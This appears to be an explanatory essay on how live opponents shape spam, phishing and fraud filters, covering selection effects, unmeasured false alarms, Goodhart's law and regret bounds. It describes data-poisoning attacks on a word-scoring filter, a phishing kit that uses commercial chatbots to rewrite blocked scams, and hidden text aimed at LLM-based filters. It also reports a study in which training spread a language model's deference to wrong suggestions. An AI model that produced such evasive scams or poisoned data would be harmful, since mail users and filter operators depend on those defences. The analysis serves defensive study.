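# Adversarial deployment as a training signal: what live opponents select for and what goes unmeasured

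## How a live opponent becomes a source of training data

Adversarial deployment means using a system in the field against an opponent who changes tactics in response to it. Examples include spam filters, payment-fraud detectors, radio jammers, military drones, and chatbots that some users try to trick. Operators record what got through and what did not, use those records to update the system, and redeploy it, so the opponent's choices help determine which examples the next version learns from.

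### One filter through a full cycle

*Facebook Immune System*, by Stein, Chen and Mangla, gives an example from Facebook's early fight with phishers, who use deceptive messages to steal passwords and payment details. The phishers took over accounts and sent the victims' friends, hundreds at a time, messages with predictable subject lines and links to fake sites. The repetition made the messages easy to filter, so the phishers broke up the wording with punctuation, HTML tags and images, and spread the messages over more channels. Facebook's engineers turned to evidence that was harder to disguise, such as how many users had marked a message as spam and the network address it came from. The address checks forced the attackers onto botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and proxies around the world. That attack died out, although similar ones kept coming.

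The cycle has five steps: the operator deploys the filter, observes the traffic, and labels some of it as hostile or harmless, then someone updates the filter, and the opponent reacts. Stein and colleagues divide this cycle into phases by which side has the advantage. During "Attack", nobody has noticed the campaign. During "Detect", the defenders know of it but are still training a model or extending a blocklist. "Defense" begins when the attack stops working, and "Mutate" begins when the attacker has noticed this and looks for a way around it. In one phishing attack they chart, the defenders detected the campaign only in the eighth hour, after each batch of stolen accounts had helped to capture the next.

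In email, users do much of the labelling, and every later step depends on it. Google (2007) thanked Gmail users for pressing the "Report Spam" button and told them that their reports were the only reason the filter worked. *Understanding Gmail's spam filters* (Kumaran, 2022) still described machine learning "powered by user feedback". These reports are part of the filter's training signal, which is the recorded outcomes that a system or its builders use to decide what to change. The rest of the signal comes from traffic logs and from what engineers find when they read samples.

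A training signal can shrink while the attacks continue. The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association, collects phishing emails forwarded by its members and the public. Its *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2025* (2026) counts 45,355 email campaigns in the quarter, down from 81,710 in the quarter before, while the number of phishing sites fell by only 4 percent. APWG attributes the drop in campaigns to mail systems blocking the forwarded emails as harmful, so the defences were also blocking reports of attacks. The two counts come partly from different channels, so the gap between them is only a rough guide to how much went unreported.

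Opponents can also plant training data deliberately. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes exploratory attacks, which probe or slip past a finished filter, from causative attacks, which corrupt the data for the next round of training. It demonstrates a causative attack on SpamBayes, a filter that scores each word by how often it has appeared in spam. The attacker sends messages stuffed with the contents of a dictionary. Once the filter trains on them as spam, it counts ordinary words as evidence of spam and sends the user's legitimate mail to the junk folder. In a training set of 10,000 messages, a small percentage of these was enough. The attacker hopes the user will give up and switch the filter off. The paper adds that known attacks by real spammers tend to be exploratory. Spammers therefore usually influence the training data less directly,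 by choosing what to send, which determines what there is to label.

### Counting the errors

A filter can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is a harmless case that the filter treats as hostile, and a miss is a hostile case that it lets through. The catch rate, or recall, is the share of all hostile cases that the filter stops. Precision is the share of stopped cases that were hostile.

The table below applies this to a million emails, combining a recent spam rate with older error rates only as an illustration. Kaspersky (2026), a security company, put spam at 44.99 percent of world email traffic in 2025, rounded here to 45. The error rates are those Google gave for Gmail in 2015. According to eWeek's *Google Taps Neural Network Tech to Bolster Anti-Spam Efforts*, about 0.1 percent of the average inbox was spam, and the filter wrongly caught 0.05 percent of wanted mail.

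| | Spam | Wanted mail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 449,450 | 275 (false alarms) | 449,725 |
| Delivered | 550 (misses) | 549,725 | 550,275 |
| Total | 450,000 | 550,000 | 1,000,000 |

The catch rate is 449,450 out of 450,000, or 99.88 percent, and the precision is 449,450 out of 449,725, or 99.94 percent. Accuracy, the share of all cases that the system gets right, is a poor substitute for these measures when hostile cases are rare. Google gives developers the example of a model that never raises an alarm, which is useless but still 99 percent accurate if 1 percent of cases are positive.

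The errors also differ in how much harm they do. A miss irritates the reader, but a false alarm can hide an important message, and Fawcett, in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, argues that false alarms are usually far worse. If a false alarm is ten times as harmful as a miss, as in one of his worked examples, the 275 false alarms in the table do five times as much harm as the 550 misses. Because delay also does harm, Stein and colleagues would rather accept a false-alarm rate of 2 percent today, when an attack affects 1,000 users, than 1 percent tomorrow, when it affects 100,000.

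Nobody has a complete count of a deployed filter's errors. Users complain about misses, but false alarms sit in a spam folder that few people open. In *The War Against Spam*, Taylor and Fingal (2007) took the fact that Gmail users rarely felt the need to check that folder as a sign of high precision. It may well be, but users would also rarely check the folder if they had simply stopped looking, and they can't report false alarms they don't see. Fraud detection has a harder version of this problem, the censored outcome, which nobody can observe because the system's own action prevented it.

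### Opponents who react, and four things that resemble them

An adaptive opponent is one whose next move depends on what the system did before. An oblivious opponent would have moved the same way regardless. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, state the difference formally for a learner that takes an action x in each round and suffers a loss f. The opponent is oblivious if, for every round t and any two histories of earlier actions,

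fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, xₜ) = fₜ(x′₁, …, x′ₜ₋₁, xₜ).

The equality means that today's loss depends on the learner's action today but not on its earlier actions. This may not hold against an adaptive opponent. *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a phishing kit that adapts automatically, testing scam emails against spam filters and rewriting the blocked ones until they get through.

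In *Adversarial Classification*, an early paper on the problem, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) observed that data-mining methods assumed data to be independent of the miner's activities, whereas a deployed spam filter causes its own data to change. They modelled the contest as a game between classifier and adversary. They also pointed out that existing methods for handling changing data would not solve the problem, because they did not allow the change to depend on the classifier.

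Ordinary drift is change that does not depend on the classifier. For example, Fawcett found that the word "christmas" surged in spam late in the year, and he recalls the flood of advertisements in April 2003 for playing cards showing "Iraq's Most Wanted". By contrast, spammers wrote "v.ia.g.ra" in response to filters.

It can be hard to tell whether an opponent changed tactics in response to a defence or for unrelated reasons, as a case from Microsoft (2026) shows. Its researchers wrote a rule to find emails containing Unicode tag characters, which most screens do not display but software still reads. The first version fired on harmless messages with the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which use the same characters, so the researchers exempted them. On 8 February 2026 the rule matched roughly 21,000 messages, and the next day it matched more than 1.3 million. A phishing campaign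 had started to place an invisible character inside words such as "funding", so that a filter searching for the word would miss it. Weekday volume had fallen by about 80 percent by late March, and after 15 May the trick became rare, although the campaign continued without it. The sender could have been reacting to filters, or could have changed mailing software for unrelated reasons. Other layers of Microsoft's defences flagged over 99 percent of the messages without relying on the characters, so it is unlikely that this one rule made the sender drop the trick, though the trick may have stopped working against filters in general.

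Adversarial training also exposes a learner to attacks, but the developers generate them, usually with a program limited to the techniques its designers gave it. Live opponents use a wider range of techniques, including old ones. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) reports more than a million phishing emails since April with hidden passages of harmless prose, a trick that spammers devised against word-scoring filters and now use against filters built on language models. (Barracuda sells email security, and the count is its own.) *Introducing Adaptive Continuous Adversarial Training (ACAT) to Enhance ML Robustness* (2024), which makes adversarial training continuous and tests it on a spam filter, is a borderline case. Such a scheme is adversarial deployment if its samples are attacks caught in live traffic, but it remains a simulation, however often it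 runs, if a generator supplies them.

In self-play, a system trains against copies or earlier versions of itself, as some game-playing programs do. One developer owns and sets the rules for both sides, whereas a spammer has separate aims and a separate budget. The phishing kit that Udinmwen describes is near the border between self-play and adversarial deployment because it runs on commercial chatbots, including Claude and ChatGPT. If a mail provider built its filter on one of the same models, that model would both write the attacks and judge them. This would still be adversarial deployment, since a criminal with money at stake decides what to send, but the attacks might include only the kinds that the model readily writes.

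Red teaming before release comes closest to facing a live opponent, because the people a developer asks to attack its system adapt, but they also report what they find and stop when the job ends. Researchers who test a filter already in service are a borderline case. After Microsoft exempted the flag emojis, most of the remaining matches came from email-security gateways, mailbox providers and researchers who were forwarding or testing messages with tag characters. These messages arrived in live traffic but were not meant to defraud anyone, and a filter retrained on them as attacks would have adapted to researchers' habits. The phishing campaign adopted the characters only after a year of red-team write-ups and conference talks had made them well known.

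### Who does the updating

An algorithm, a researcher or a customer can perform the update step. In Gmail, algorithms learn from users' reports. At Microsoft, researchers changed a rule by hand when they exempted the flags. A company that replaces one vendor's filter with another's also performs an update, because it changes the mix of filters in use even if no individual filter changes.

All of these can be treated as selection, and the reason is an identity from evolutionary biology, the Price equation. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes it as

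Δθ̄ = Cov(w, θ) + E(w Δθ).

Here θ is any measurable trait of the competing variants, such as a filter's catch rate, and θ̄ is its average. The relative fitness w is the factor by which a variant's share grows or shrinks. The covariance term gives the change caused by some variants gaining share from others, and the remaining term gives the change within the variants.

Selection by buyers is the simplest case. Suppose two filters each hold half the market, one with a catch rate of 90 percent and the other with 98, and customers leave the weaker one until its share falls to a quarter. The average catch rate rises from 94 to 96 percent although neither product has changed, and the covariance term accounts for the whole increase. Engineers do the same thing within one firm when they try several patches and keep the one with the best results. The equation also applies to retraining, even though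 retraining adjusts a single set of parameters and involves no population. Frank shows that as variants cluster more tightly around their average, the regression of fitness on the trait becomes a gradient, the slope of performance with respect to the parameters. The equation then describes a step of gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network.

Frank is explicit that this is a way of partitioning change, not an empirical hypothesis. It cannot show that a particular loop makes a filter better, but it does show where to look, because w stands for whatever decided which variants spread, which need not be what the operator cares about. When the opponent is live, its tactics and the gaps in the record both affect w. Any such loop therefore raises two questions. The first is which traits improve the recorded results against this opponent. The second is what never enters the record,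 such as a wanted message in an unopened junk folder or the attacks that a different filter would have provoked.

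## What selection does to properties nobody scores

A loop of deployment and updating can spread a trait that did nothing to help the versions that carry it. The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated the same effect with a toy in his 1984 book *The Nature of Selection*. *From Toys to Games* (Luque 2016) describes the toy as a container with four platforms, each with narrower holes than the one above. Balls of several sizes and colours start at the top, and when someone shakes the toy, only the smallest reach the bottom. The smallest balls happen to be green, so green balls collect at the bottom even though the toy sorts only by size.

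*Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Sober, 2008) distinguishes selection *for* a trait from selection *of* a trait. There is selection for a trait when having it causes individuals to survive and reproduce better, and selection of a trait when individuals with it have a higher average fitness than those without it, for whatever reason. A spam filter's fitness is whatever makes one version spread at the expense of others, such as the share of spam it catches. If the versions that catch the most spam also block the most wanted mail, there is selection for catching spam and selection of blocking wanted mail.

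The philosopher Jerry Fodor doubted that the theory of natural selection could support this distinction, since nature has no conscious selector and, in his view, there are no laws about which traits are fitter. Sober replies that "selection for" is a causal claim and that causal facts settle it, even when two traits always occur together. In the toy, for example, a large green ball would have stayed near the top. An engineer can run the same test on a filter by building a version with the usual catch rate but fewer false alarms. If it spreads as fast as its rivals, there was no selection for overblocking, which only accompanied the catch rate. The result might differ if customers judged filters by how many messages they blocked, because overblocking would then win customers and be selected for.

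Selection does not require removal, although the toy suggests it does. Luque describes a computer game in which each blue ball makes two copies of itself per generation and each red ball makes one. The game starts with one ball of each colour, and by the sixth generation there are 243 blue balls and 32 red ones, although no ball has disappeared. Similarly, in a growing market for security software, every vendor may gain customers while the mix shifts towards the fastest-growing product and whatever traits come with it.

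### The Price equation for a deployed system

The Price equation, which the previous section gave in terms of relative fitness, measures selection of a trait. With raw fitness W, such as a catch rate, it reads

Δz̄ = Cov(W, z) / W̄ + E(W Δz) / W̄.

Let z be the trait, and let a bar mark an average over all versions in use. Suppose version i handles a share qᵢ of the traffic, and selection changes this to qᵢWᵢ/W̄. Its trait may also change, from zᵢ to zᵢ + Δzᵢ. The new average is then the sum of qᵢ(Wᵢ/W̄)(zᵢ + Δzᵢ). Subtracting the old average leaves [E(Wz) − W̄z̄]/W̄, which is the covariance of W and z divided by mean fitness, plus the term in Δz. These steps don't depend on biology or on why some versions did better.

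The covariance term is positive when versions with more of the trait tend to gain share. Dividing by mean fitness makes the comparison relative, so a filter that catches 90 percent of spam gains no advantage over rivals that also catch 90 percent.

The other term covers transmission. In biology this is the difference between parents and offspring, and in a deployed system it is the change that retraining, patches and new settings make to each version between rounds. These changes are weighted by W, so a change to a version that is becoming more common counts for more. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes worked entirely through this term, since there was only one filter, with no rivals, and its false alarms rose when it retrained on poisoned mail. Transmission can also work against selection. Frank's earlier paper, *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*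 (2011), describes a balance in which selection improves a trait as fast as transmission degrades it. In a filter, selection may instead make false alarms more common while engineers' fixes reduce them.

### Four filters and one round of selection

Suppose four versions of a mail filter each handle a quarter of the traffic, and the operator then reassigns traffic in proportion to each version's catch rate. A version's false-alarm rate is the share of harmless messages it blocks.

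| Version | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1% | 25% | 20.0% |
| B | 0.7 | 1% | 25% | 23.3% |
| C | 0.8 | 2% | 25% | 26.7% |
| D | 0.9 | 4% | 25% | 30.0% |

The average catch rate is 0.75 and the average false-alarm rate is 2 percent. The average product of the two rates across versions is (0.6 + 0.7 + 1.6 + 3.6)/4 = 1.625. The covariance is 1.625 − 0.75 × 2 = 0.125, and dividing it by the average catch rate of 0.75 gives 0.167. One round therefore raises the average false-alarm rate from 2 to about 2.17 percent, although no version changed and nobody chose the increase. The average catch rate rises from 75 to 76.7 percent. In the earlier illustration of a million emails, 550,000 of them wanted, the higher false-alarm rate would block about 900 more wanted messages.

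If the catch rates stayed the same, ten rounds would bring the average false-alarm rate to 3.35 percent and the average catch rate to 86.3 percent. This projection needs the whole table because, as Frank showed in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012), the equation in its most general form contains too little information to trace selection over several rounds. A live opponent would change the table, though. Once D handled most of the mail, spammers would have more reason to try to get past it, and its catch rate might fall until the covariance shrank or changed sign.

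Engineers could hold the average at 2 percent through transmission. If they worked only on D, they would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 4 to about 3.44 percent to cancel one round of selection, and the next round would push the average up again.

With other false-alarm rates, the same selection can leave the average unchanged or lower it. If A to D had rates of 2, 1, 1 and 2 percent, the covariance would be zero and the average would stay at 1.5 percent, but only for one round. C and D would then have a larger share, so the covariance would become positive and the average would start to rise slowly. Zero covariance in one round therefore doesn't keep a property stable in later rounds. With only a few versions, chance alone will usually produce some covariance, as it did with the green balls.

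If the rates were 4, 2, 1 and 1 percent, the average would fall from 2 to 1.83 percent, an unintended improvement. Whether a loop's side effects are good or bad depends largely on how its versions differ. If versions use the same evidence but differ in how suspicious a message must look before they block it, those with fewer misses will have more false alarms. A version with better evidence can reduce both. So a loop that mostly tightens thresholds is likely to increase false alarms, while one that finds better evidence may reduce them by accident.

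*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) tested the covariance account on language models. The population is the set of possible answers to prompts, and an answer's fitness is its probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Retraining counts as selection when single answers compete, though it counts as transmission when whole filters do. The transmission term is zero for any trait that can be read from the text, because training doesn't change the text of a given answer.

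Soubki and colleagues trained a small model on arithmetic questions with four options. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, but the reward depended only on whether the model answered correctly. When the training suggestions were right at least half the time, the trained model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. When they were right 25 percent of the time (chance level) or 10 percent, changing the suggestion had almost no effect by the end of training. Deference had spread because it went along with correct answers, a process they call trait hitchhiking. The change they calculated from the covariances differed from the measured change by less than 0.033, on a scale with a maximum of 1. The training involved no opponent, so it is evidence for the mechanism but not for the size of the effect in the field.

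### Why false alarms rarely enter the score

An unscored property is a quality of a system that matters but does not enter its training signal. False alarms are the most common example, because they are harder to notice than missed attacks. When an attack succeeds, a phishing message reaches someone who can report it, or money leaves an account. A false alarm affects a bystander, someone who is neither the system's operator nor its opponent. The sender of a wrongly blocked email may assume the recipient is busy, and the recipient does not know the email was sent. If the mail server deletes the email outright, it has been, in Fawcett's words, "discarded without a trace". A chatbot that refuses a harmless request makes the same kind of error, although its user at least sees the refusal.

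Such losses can be large enough to matter. Agarwal, Padmanabhan and Joseph (2007), in *Addressing Email Loss with SureMail*, found that 0.71 to 1.02 percent of the email they measured over several months vanished without notice to the sender or the intended recipient. Spam filtering was a significant cause but not the only one. Mail systems have changed a great deal since, so these figures don't indicate present rates.

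A more recent case concerns shared internet addresses. Addresses are scarce, so many internet providers put hundreds or thousands of customers behind a single one. If a website slows or blocks that address because one customer misbehaves, it slows or blocks the others too. Giotsas and Fayed, in *One IP address, many users*, studied this at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for websites. They trained a classifier to recognise shared addresses and found that websites using Cloudflare limited traffic from them three times as often as traffic from other addresses. Yet Cloudflare's bot detector classed an average of only 7 percent of requests from shared addresses as automated, compared with 13.1 percent for the others. Some of the difference in limiting may come from volume, since a thousand people send more requests than one. The people affected did not choose to share an address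 and do not know that they do, so they can hardly complain. They are also concentrated in places with few addresses per user, including much of Africa and South Asia.

People who are told about a decision may still not contest it. Content ID, YouTube's system for finding copyrighted material in videos, produced more than 2.2 billion claims in 2024, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. Uploaders disputed 0.54 percent of automated claims and 1.13 percent of manual ones. Over 65 percent of all disputes ended in the uploader's favour, usually because the claimant released the claim or failed to respond in time. If disputes over automated claims succeeded at the same rate, uploaders overturned about 0.35 percent of them. An uploader may leave a claim alone because it is right or because a dispute is not worth the trouble, and the count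 of disputes does not show which. Putting the system's precision at 99.65 percent would therefore mean assuming that all the remaining claims were correct. A claimant's failure to respond also does not prove that the claim was wrong.

Missing complaints also distort what a filter learns. *Practical learning from one-sided feedback* (2007) considers systems that receive labels for only one of their two possible decisions, as when users never check mail marked as spam. Such feedback can badly impair algorithms such as the perceptron, a simple classifier that adjusts its weights after each error. The filter becomes stricter when users report delivered spam, but it gets no correction when it hides mail they wanted. Operators can collect the missing labels through random sampling. Hotmail asked volunteers to classify randomly chosen messages from their own incoming mail, including mail headed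 for the junk folder, and a payment company can let through a few randomly chosen transactions it would otherwise block.

### Goodhart's law, with and without an opponent

A loop that improves its score while making the service worse recalls Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a regularity found in statistics "will tend to collapse" when someone puts pressure on it in order to control something. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which selecting on a measure can break its link with the goal:

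- **Regressional:** the measure is the goal plus noise, so the highest scorers owe part of their score to luck.
- **Extremal:** selection pushes the system into unfamiliar conditions where the old relationship no longer holds.
- **Causal:** the operator's own intervention breaks the link.
- **Adversarial:** someone else with different goals breaks it.

One adversarial form requires only an opponent who knows what the operator will select. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the operator's measure is M = G + X, where G is the operator's goal and X is whatever else raises the measure. The opponent favours cases in which X is correlated with the opponent's own goal. When the operator keeps the cases with high M, many have a high X and so serve the opponent. Suppose a filter is more likely to pass messages from long-established accounts. Account age is X, and a criminal can get messages through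 by stealing old accounts. Phishers on Facebook also used stolen accounts.

The adversarial category also includes the cobra effect, in which the incentive an operator offers creates the problem. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that the British in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. A filter vendor paid for each attack it blocked would have a similar reason to count harmless mail as attacks. Any scheme that pays by score, such as Ukraine's points for drone units, needs safeguards against this.

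The four filters in the table show a Goodhart effect if the goal is to minimise harm. The earlier example had 450,000 spam and 550,000 wanted messages, and counted a false alarm as ten times as harmful as a miss. On that mix, version D misses 45,000 spam messages and blocks 22,000 wanted ones, for a total harm of 265,000 units. The totals for A, B and C are 235,000, 190,000 and 200,000. B therefore does the least harm and D the most, but selection by catch rate favours D. Average harm rises from 222,500 to about 224,200 units in the first round and would approach 265,000 if selection continued.

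El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, would call this the strong form of the law, in which over-optimising the measure harms the goal. In the weak form, further optimisation is merely useless. They prove that the outcome depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed, and that harm is more likely when the distribution has a long tail, meaning that very large gaps are not especially rare. A large gap is easy to find for catch rate, because a filter that blocks all mail scores perfectly.

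The covariance account adds a way to calculate the direction and size of the side effect, one trait at a time, without first agreeing on a goal. The change may be an improvement. The account also applies when the measure remains perfectly accurate, as catch rate does throughout the example, and when no opponent has tried to manipulate anything. Goodhart's law helps explain why the covariance may change from one round to the next. To use the covariance, an operator has to record the false-alarm rate of every version before choosing among them, because after D has replaced the others, there is nothing left to compare it with.

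### Whether engineers can foresee the side effects

One could object that the comparison with evolution is misleading because engineers, unlike natural selection, have foresight. They can guess without the Price equation that a stricter filter will block more wanted mail. They can also include the unwanted trait in the score, and Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty for it. If the operator of the four filters scores each by its catch rate minus ten times its false-alarm rate, the scores become 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. One round of selection then lowers the average false-alarm rate from 2 to 1.95 percent and leaves the average catch rate at 75 percent.

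The penalty works only if someone counts the false alarms. If the operator learns of only one in ten, the penalty's effective weight drops from ten to one, and the average false-alarm rate rises to 2.15 percent. With no penalty, it would have risen to 2.17 percent, so an engineer who foresees the problem and designs the right penalty can still get almost none of the benefit.

Engineers may also treat misses and false positives differently. Fawcett quotes a practitioner who regards the filtering rate as a measure of performance to optimise, and false positives as bugs to remove. This treats false positives as serious, but engineers usually start debugging only after someone reports a bug, whereas they measure the filtering rate in every round. Microsoft's researchers could exempt the flag emojis because they saw which harmless messages their rule had matched.

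Animal breeders select deliberately and still get side effects they did not intend. Soubki and colleagues quote Darwin's warning that a breeder "will almost certainly modify unintentionally other parts of the structure". They also cite the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev, who began breeding silver foxes for tameness alone in 1959. Within a few generations the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails. An engineer can penalise false alarms because they are a familiar problem, but cannot write a penalty for a side effect that nobody has thought of. Such a side effect may also be harder to notice than floppy ears when it appears.

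Harm can occur even when people foresee it, as happened with shared internet addresses. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, had warned that blocking a shared address would punish innocent users. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, repeated the warning in 2015, noting that a block could affect a provider's entire subscriber base. A decade later, Giotsas and Fayed still found the threefold difference in rate limiting. Website operators set those limits. They had not issued the warnings, and they had no easy way to tell which addresses were shared. In Cloudflare's evaluation of its own bot detection, the system showed no such bias, so the harm was avoidable.

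With a live opponent, engineers would also have to predict its response, which helps determine which versions do well in the next round. The Price equation cannot make that prediction. Soubki and colleagues describe it as a way to account for changes that have already happened, and they recommend measuring unwanted traits throughout training instead of only at the end. Even good predictions may have little effect when buyers do the selecting. If customers compare the four filters by catch rate alone, version B loses share from the first round, even though it does the least harm and even if its engineers foresaw everything.

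## What a learner can be promised when its opponent reacts

Engineers who cannot predict an opponent can still choose among several policies by trial and error. Online learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how well this can work. In each round of the contest, the learner picks one of N options, such as N versions of a filter, suffers a loss between 0 and 1, and uses what it observed to make the next pick. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives spam filtering as an example.

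### Hedge and its guarantee

The best-known algorithm for this problem is probably Hedge, also called multiplicative weights, which Freund and Schapire published in 1997. According to the survey *Online Learning* (2018), it generalises an older method, the weighted majority algorithm. It has four steps:

1. Give every option a weight of 1.
2. Pick an option at random, with probability proportional to its weight.
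3. Observe the loss ℓ of every option in this round, including the ones not picked.
4. Multiply each option's weight by e^(−ηℓ), where the learning rate η is a small positive number, and return to step 2.

Hedge performs selection in the sense of the Price equation. If its weights are shares of traffic, Hedge moves traffic towards versions with low losses, much as the operator of the four filters moved traffic towards versions with high catch rates.

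External regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed option, with the opponent's moves held as they were. For N options and T rounds, Hedge's expected external regret is at most

√((T ln N)/2).

The result comes from a 2006 textbook by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, and *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates it. The proof tracks the sum of all the weights. The sum shrinks fast when Hedge loses a lot, because Hedge loses a lot only when the heavily weighted options do. But the sum can't fall below the weight of the best option, which is e^(−ηL) if that option's total loss is L. Together, these two facts limit the regret to (ln N)/η + ηT/8. A small η makes Hedge slow to abandon bad options, and a large one makes it overreact to single rounds. Setting η to √(8 ln N/T) balances the two terms and gives the bound.

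For four filters and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 83, or 0.008 a round. For 1,000 filters it is only 186. The average regret per round shrinks towards zero as T grows, and this holds for every sequence of losses, as *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) points out. No algorithm can guarantee a better rate. To see why, suppose a separate coin toss decides whether each option loses 0 or 1 in each round. Every algorithm's expected loss is then T/2, but with many options and a long game, the best option's total loss will by chance be about √((T ln N)/2) lower.

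The guarantee has three limits. First, low regret can still mean high loss. If every filter misses half the attacks, Hedge will too. Second, Hedge requires the losses of options it did not pick. A mail provider can get these by running several filters on the same message, but many learners see only the result of the option they chose, which is called bandit feedback. EXP3, a version of Hedge for bandit feedback, has a bound of √(2TN ln N), which is 333 in the four-filter case. The third limit, which matters most here, is that the bound compares all options using the attacks the opponent actually sent.

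### When strictness changes tomorrow's attacks

Suppose an operator chooses between a lenient and a strict setting in each round, and attackers decide how many attacks to send based on how they did in the previous round. The base loss is 0.7 after a lenient round and 0.1 after a strict one. Using the strict setting adds 0.1 to that round's loss, because it blocks some harmless cases. To keep the example simple, assume that strictness deters future attacks but doesn't affect those already under way.

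| Setting in this round | Loss after a lenient round | Loss after a strict round |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Strict | 0.8 | 0.2 |

An operator who is always lenient loses 0.7 a round but has zero external regret, because being strict in the same rounds would have lost 0.8. An operator who is always strict loses only 0.2 a round but has an external regret of 0.1, because being lenient in the same rounds would have lost 0.1 less. Ranking the two policies by external regret therefore puts the lenient one first, even though it loses three and a half times as much.

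Arora, Dekel and Tewari proposed policy regret to fix this. It also compares the learner with the best fixed option, but lets the opponent react as it would have to that option. If Xₜ is the learner's action in round t, y is a fixed alternative and fₜ is the loss, which may depend on all actions so far, the two measures are

external regret = max over y of E[Σ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ) − fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁, y)],

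policy regret = E[Σ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ)] − min over y of Σ fₜ(y, …, y).

They are equal if the opponent is oblivious. In the example, the best fixed option is to be strict, so always being lenient has a policy regret of 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 per round.

External regret compares the learner's result with an impossible alternative, in which the learner plays different actions but the opponent still reacts to the ones it really played. Arora, Dekel and Tewari note that an algorithm could exploit this. If one action always led the opponent to assign the maximum loss to every option in the next round, the algorithm could repeat that action forever and have almost no external regret, because all the alternatives would look equally bad.

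Hedge has a milder form of the problem. In every round of the example, it observes a loss 0.1 lower for lenient than for strict, so it shifts weight to lenient. Over 10,000 rounds it would play strict about 295 times, nearly all of them early on. Its external regret would be about 29, within its guaranteed bound of 59, but its total loss would be about 6,850, more than three times the 2,000 that an operator who was always strict would lose.

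No algorithm could do well on both measures here. If the operator is strict in S of the T rounds, the external regret is 0.1 × S and the policy regret is about 0.5 × (T − S), so making one small makes the other large. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, proved that such conflicts exist even though policy regret looks like the more demanding standard. Their example uses gains instead of losses. The learner gains 1/2 for playing the same action a third time in a row, 1 for switching after playing the same action twice, and nothing if its previous two actions differed. A learner that always repeats one action has no policy regret, since every fixed action gains 1/2 a round. But it has large external regret, because switching in any given round would have gained 1.

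The same paper argues that the conflict may not arise in practice, because real opponents pursue their own interests instead of trying to maximise the learner's regret. It proves that if both sides use stable algorithms with low external regret, both will also have low policy regret. An algorithm is stable if changing the last few moves it has seen barely changes what it does next. Hedge and EXP3 are both stable, but the attackers in the strict and lenient example are not, since a single round completely changes their behaviour. The result also doesn't account for an opponent who adapts slowly but would have behaved quite differently if the learner had played differently for longer, because its version of policy regret changes only the learner's last m actions.

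### Why it helps to hold a policy still

Policy regret is the better target, but no bandit algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against every adaptive opponent. Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove this with an opponent who reacts only to the learner's first action. The opponent chooses an action that the learner has some probability p of playing first. If the learner does play it first, it loses 1 in every later round whatever it does, and otherwise it loses nothing. Its expected loss over T rounds is about pT, while a learner who had stuck to some other action would have lost nothing, so policy regret grows in proportion to T. External regret is zero throughout. An opponent who can copy the calculations of the EXP3 algorithm can also make its losses grow in proportion to T, by setting the loss of each option equal to the probability that EXP3 will pick it, although sticking to any single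 option would have done far better.

The first opponent relies on unlimited memory of the learner's actions. An opponent has memory m if its behaviour depends only on the learner's last m actions and the current one, so the attackers in the strict and lenient example have a memory of 1. Arora, Dekel and Tewari show how to convert an ordinary algorithm into one with a guarantee on policy regret against opponents with limited memory. Their method, mini-batching, divides the rounds into batches of equal length, and the original algorithm treats each batch as one round. It picks an action at the start of the batch, the learner repeats that action until the end, and the algorithm then receives only the average loss.

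The strict and lenient example shows why this works. Suppose an operator is usually lenient and tries being strict for a single round. The loss in that round is 0.8, because the attackers are still reacting to the lenient round before it. In the next round, when the operator is lenient again, the loss is only 0.1. Comparing the two, the operator would conclude that being lenient was far better, because the benefit of the strict round was credited to the lenient one. With batches of ten rounds, the average loss per round is (0.8 + 9 × 0.2)/10 = 0.26 for a strict batch after a lenient one and (0.1 + 9 × 0.7)/10 = 0.64 for a lenient batch after a strict one, so being strict now looks better. If the operator also knows that the attackers' memory is one round, it can discard the first round of every batch and measure exactly 0.2 and 0.7.

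Long batches have a price, since they leave fewer chances to learn. If the original algorithm has an external regret of at most R(J) after J rounds, the batched version with batches of length τ > m has a policy regret of at most

τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

The first term grows with longer batches, because each bad choice lasts longer. The second covers the rounds at the start of each batch in which the opponent is still reacting to the previous batch. If R(J) grows like J^q, batches of length T^((1−q)/(2−q)) balance the two terms, and the policy regret grows like T^(1/(2−q)). For EXP3, q is 1/2, so a bound of order T^(1/2) on external regret becomes one of order T^(2/3) on policy regret. Ignoring constant factors, a million rounds would need batches of 100, and the bound would rise from 1,000 to 10,000. In 2012 nobody knew whether a different method could do better. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues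 report that Dekel and others proved in 2014 that T^(2/3) is the best possible rate for this bandit problem.

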